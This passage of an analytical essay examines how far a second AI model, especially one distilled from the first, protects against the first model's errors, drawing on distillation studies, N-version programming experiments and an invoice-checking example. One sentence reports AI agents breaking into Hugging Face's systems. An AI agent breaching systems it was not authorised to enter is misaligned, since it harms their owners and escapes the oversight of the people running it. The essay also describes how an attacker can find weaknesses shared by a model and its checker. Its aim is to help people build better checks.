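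Agarwal and colleagues report that the students copied their teachers closely, including mistakes on jets that the other five teachers classified correctly. Errors common to all the models therefore can't explain these shared mistakes. The students copied them even though their training also included the correct label for every jet. However, unlike a follower language model, a jet tagger chooses between two classes and has no earlier training on web text. These students also learned from the teachers' probabilities for 1.2 million jets, while a follower of a proprietary model usually has only its written answers.

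*HuluOPD* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from models that read both images and text. It distilled five medical specialist models, for images such as ultrasound scans and dental X-rays, into each of two students. The students first trained on some of the specialists' written answers, which nobody had corrected, and then used on-policy distillation with forward KL.

The researchers compared each student before and after distillation on questions that both the student and its teacher got wrong.

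| Student | Chose the teacher's wrong option before | Chose it after |
|---|---|---|
| HuluMed-4B | 55% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44% | 65% |

The students also became less accurate on the questions their teachers got wrong. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that HuluMed-4B repeated roughly 40% of its teachers' mistakes before distillation and 57% afterwards. This estimate is rough because some of the questions weren't multiple choice.

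These increases are large, but they don't show how much came from the particular teacher. Agreement was already 55% and 44% before distillation. Zhang and colleagues also didn't include a student trained by a different specialist, which might have moved towards the same tempting wrong options as it got better at reading scans. General improvement doesn't explain the fall in accuracy on the teachers' mistakes as easily, since it should have made the students better on those questions too.

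The students still gained roughly ten times as many correct answers as they lost. Their accuracy rose about three times as much on questions that the teachers answered correctly as it fell on the others, and the teachers were right much more often than wrong. HuluMed-4B made fewer mistakes overall after distillation, but 64% of them were on questions that its teacher also got wrong, compared with 38% before.

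A student can therefore learn its teacher's individual mistakes when it trains on the teacher's probabilities for a narrow task. No one yet knows how large this effect is for a general assistant that learns from text and then goes through its own RL.

Outsiders could get a partial answer without training any models. They could look for questions on which one frontier model repeatedly gives a wrong answer that no other frontier model gives. If Claude had 100 such mistakes, and a model from a laboratory accused of distilling Claude repeated 15 of them while models from other laboratories repeated about 5, the difference would be unlikely to come from mistakes that models commonly make. The test would underestimate how many errors the follower had inherited, because it would miss any that Claude shares with another frontier model.

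## How much protection does a distilled second model add?

Suppose a company has two models read the amount due on every scanned invoice. A clerk looks at any invoice on which they disagree, so the company pays the wrong amount only if both models are wrong. If the first model is wrong with probability p, the second with probability q, and the correlation between their failures is r, both are wrong with probability

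pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The correlation is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the two models always fail together. The first term is the rate for unrelated models, and the second is what the correlation adds. If the first model is wrong on 10% of invoices, the formula gives these results for four possible second models:

| Second model | q | r | Both wrong | Share of the first model's mistakes that get through | Invoices for the clerk |
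|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able, unrelated | 10% | 0 | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| Equally able, related | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 9% |
| Equally able, closely related | 10% | 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% | 3.6% |
| Weaker, less related | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% | 32% | 23.6% |

These inputs are only illustrative. The κ scores in studies of shared errors measure something else, so they can't stand in for r. The table also slightly understates the protection, because the clerk would notice if both models were wrong but gave different amounts.

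The weaker model makes twice as many mistakes as the related one, yet it lets fewer wrong payments through because its mistakes are less correlated with the first model's. If that correlation were about 0.29 instead of 0.1, both models would be wrong on 5.5% of invoices, the same as with the related model. With the weaker model's correlation at 0.1, a second model as accurate as the related one would match its protection at a correlation of about 0.24.

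### Fewer mistakes, or almost none?

People who worry about shared flaws sometimes argue that they defeat the purpose of having many models. Others reply that they only make a second model less valuable. For two equally reliable models, the formula gives a simple answer. One model alone is wrong with probability p, and adding the second reduces this by

(1 − r) · p(1 − p)

Two unrelated models would get the full benefit of p(1 − p), so a correlation of 0.5 removes half of it and a correlation of 0.8 removes four fifths. This supports the second view, at least when the company only wants fewer wrong payments.

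The answer changes if the company wants failures to be extremely rare. Suppose each model fails once in a thousand cases. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in a million cases. With a correlation of 0.5, they fail together about once in 2,000. The second model still halves the failure rate, but anyone who relied on the one-in-a-million figure would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of 500.

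Tests can't easily rule out such a mistake. A company would need about three million cases without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below one in a million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable.

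The closest measurements for distilled models come from the medical models described earlier. Distillation made one of those students more accurate, but it reduced the share of its teachers' mistakes that the student would have exposed, if used as a check on them, from about 60% to 43%. Before distillation, the student would also have disagreed with its teachers more often when they were right, because it was less accurate.

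### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Software engineers had a similar debate decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts help because parts wear out independently. But as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, software doesn't automatically get the same benefit, because its faults come from its design.

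In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification and with instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

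Before the main experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

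One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

Knight and Leveson's counts also include a case where a weaker program would have been a better check. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on all 323 of those inputs, so it would have caught none of program 8's failures. Program 22, also from Irvine, was the least reliable of all 27, with 9,656 failures. But it shared only 36 of them with program 8, so it would have exposed the other 287. It would also have disagreed with program 8 more than 9,000 times when program 8 was right.

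Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misrepresenting it. An obvious objection is that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson had already noted that the programmer with the most real-time experience wrote a program with several of the shared faults. According to The Shape of Code, the use of students may explain why the programs failed so often, since later experiments with people found much lower error rates. But it wouldn't explain why the failures coincided.

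The shared specification is another possible cause, because an ambiguous instruction can mislead everyone who reads it. Knight and Leveson thought this unlikely because they had used a specification already corrected after an earlier experiment, and they found no ambiguity behind the shared faults.

They had tested only one small program, and they wrote that N-version programming might still work, though less well than theory predicted. Les Hatton later argued that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated.

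### The same experiment with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents running on 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

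Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the first circle can be vastly larger than the second.

Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence for N-version programming. But one bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so outvoting that one program accounts for much of the improvement.

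Voting could not remove the common mistake. The worst groups failed 419 times, almost certainly because two of their three programs used the wrong circle and outvoted the third. In the invoice example, one correct model is enough to alert the clerk, but a majority vote discards a correct answer whenever two related models make the same mistake.

Using agents from different companies didn't reliably prevent shared failures. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. None of the eleven admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. For this task, three Codex programs would have been safer than many mixed groups because they were better programs.

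Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. On average, 88% of the programs that passed a basic check were fully correct. Taking a majority vote among five raised this to 91%, a gain 44% as large as independent failures would have allowed.

When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. These groups were still fully correct more often than mixed ones (94% versus 91%), probably because stronger models had more programs pass the basic check and so supplied more of the single-model groups. Independence helps, but a mixed group can do worse if its members are weaker.

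The two experiments show that separately made programs can share enough mistakes to lose much of the benefit of redundancy, though some of it usually remains. Neither experiment grouped the models by which had trained on another's outputs, so the results can't show how much of the overlap came from distillation.

### When someone searches for the shared weakness

An average correlation describes how the two models behave on the inputs a system normally receives, but an opponent can choose the inputs and needs to find only one weakness that both models share.

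Suppose that 1% of invoices have an unusual layout that both models always misread. On the rest, each model is wrong about 9% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all invoices, and the correlation between their failures is only about 0.09. In ordinary use, both are wrong on 1.8% of invoices. But a fraudster who discovers the layout can get past both models every time.

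A higher correlation makes such a search easier even if the shared weaknesses are scattered. At the rates in the table, one in ten of the first model's weaknesses also works against the unrelated second model, so an opponent would need to try about ten to find a shared one. They would need to try about two against the related model with r = 0.5, and about three against the weaker model.

Distillation could also let an opponent search for the teacher's weaknesses in private. If a follower's weights are public, anyone can study it for as long as they like, then test whether the weaknesses they find also exist in the teacher. Restricting or monitoring access to the teacher would not prevent them from studying the follower. How well this works depends on how many of the teacher's weaknesses the follower inherited, which is largely unknown for released models.

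Nogueira and colleagues' results are another reason not to rely on an average. They tested ordinary inputs separately from edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did so on edge cases. An attacker would have good reason to try unusual inputs, though the researchers weren't simulating one.

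### The price of a weaker checker

The less related model may also be less capable. The best public measurements of how far cheaper alternatives lag come from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This comparison is only a rough guide to distilled followers, since some open-weight models aren't distilled from frontier models and some followers are closed.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks, where the gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

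Epoch AI says its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of cyber skills that Britain's AI Security Institute ran in July. The best open-weight model tested, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated multi-step attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

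A follower can be much further behind on the hardest tasks than its average score suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 set a new standard for exploit development among open-weight models, but The Decoder reports that it couldn't complete the most difficult levels and trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. That is plausible if the copied answers contain few solutions to such problems, although a test score can't show how a model learned.

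The buyer can't convert a lag in months directly into an error rate. A model four months behind the leader may make no more mistakes reading invoices, because the task is easy, but be unable to find a subtle flaw in a large program. The buyer therefore has to estimate q for the task and weigh it against the damage failures would do.

In the table, replacing the related model with the weaker one cuts wrong payments by 2.3 per hundred invoices but sends 14.6 more to the clerk. This is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than about six times as much as a clerk's check. If the weaker model's correlation stayed at 0.1, it could be wrong on up to 40% of invoices before it let through more wrong payments than the related model. At that error rate, though, the clerk would be checking almost 40% of invoices, so the company might do better to have people read more of them in the first place.

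An older frontier model from another company may sometimes be a better compromise than a distilled follower. A follower that is four months behind can do roughly what the best models could do four months ago. So if the first model is Claude, an older GPT or Gemini model could be about as able as a follower distilled from Claude, without having learned from Claude's answers. It may still share many of Claude's mistakes, since models from different companies often make the same ones.

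The follower's main advantage is probably its lower price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A buyer could run DeepSeek more than 40 times for the same money. But Nogueira and colleagues' results for single-model groups suggest that running the same model again mostly repeats its mistakes, so the savings would often be better spent on another kind of check.

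A downloadable model also protects a company in another way, because its supplier can't change or withdraw the copy the company already runs. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. A follower can be useful in such an emergency even if it shares some of the frontier models' blind spots. But the report gives no measure of how much GLM-5.2 helped.

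### Choosing by shared failures

A buyer can measure overlap without knowing how either model was trained. The company in the invoice example could run its first model on 2,000 past invoices with known amounts. At an error rate of 10%, the model would make about 200 mistakes. The company could then run each candidate for the second model on the same invoices and count how many of those mistakes the candidate repeats.

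The sample has to contain enough of the first model's mistakes to measure how often a candidate repeats them. If the true rate is 55%, an estimate based on 200 mistakes will usually be within about seven points of it. An estimate based on only 20 could easily be off by 20 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the related model in the table from the weaker one.

The share of mistakes repeated is also easier to interpret than a correlation. When two models have different error rates, the correlation between their errors can't reach 1. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs 8 and 20 had a correlation of 0.59, even though program 20 failed every time program 8 did. Program 20 therefore offers no protection against program 8's failures, but a buyer might reasonably take 0.59 to mean that it offers some.

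The test should match the second model's real job. A model that makes a certain mistake when writing code might still notice it when reviewing someone else's code, or might miss mistakes that it would never make itself. If the second model will be a reviewer, the buyer should therefore test it by having it review the first model's work. Some of that work should be correct, to show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. The buyer should use known outcomes or human experts, not a third model, to determine which answers are right.

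The buyer needs to count unusual and high-stakes cases separately, because the overlap in errors on routine work can hide a weakness both models share on those cases. If people may attack the system, the buyer also needs testers who look for inputs that defeat both models. A sample of past invoices won't reveal such inputs unless a fraudster has already found the weakness.

If there are too many candidates to test, comparing how they write can help narrow the list. Tieman and Markou found that models that write alike fail together somewhat more often, but the relationship is too weak to replace a test of the actual pair. In four example pairs answering difficult science questions, when at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair.

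Counting vendors is a poor substitute for such a test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes nearly identical models from Writer and Google. A company that bought both would have paid two vendors and gained almost no protection against the models' shared mistakes. Hosted models can change after purchase, so the buyer should repeat the test whenever either supplier updates its model.
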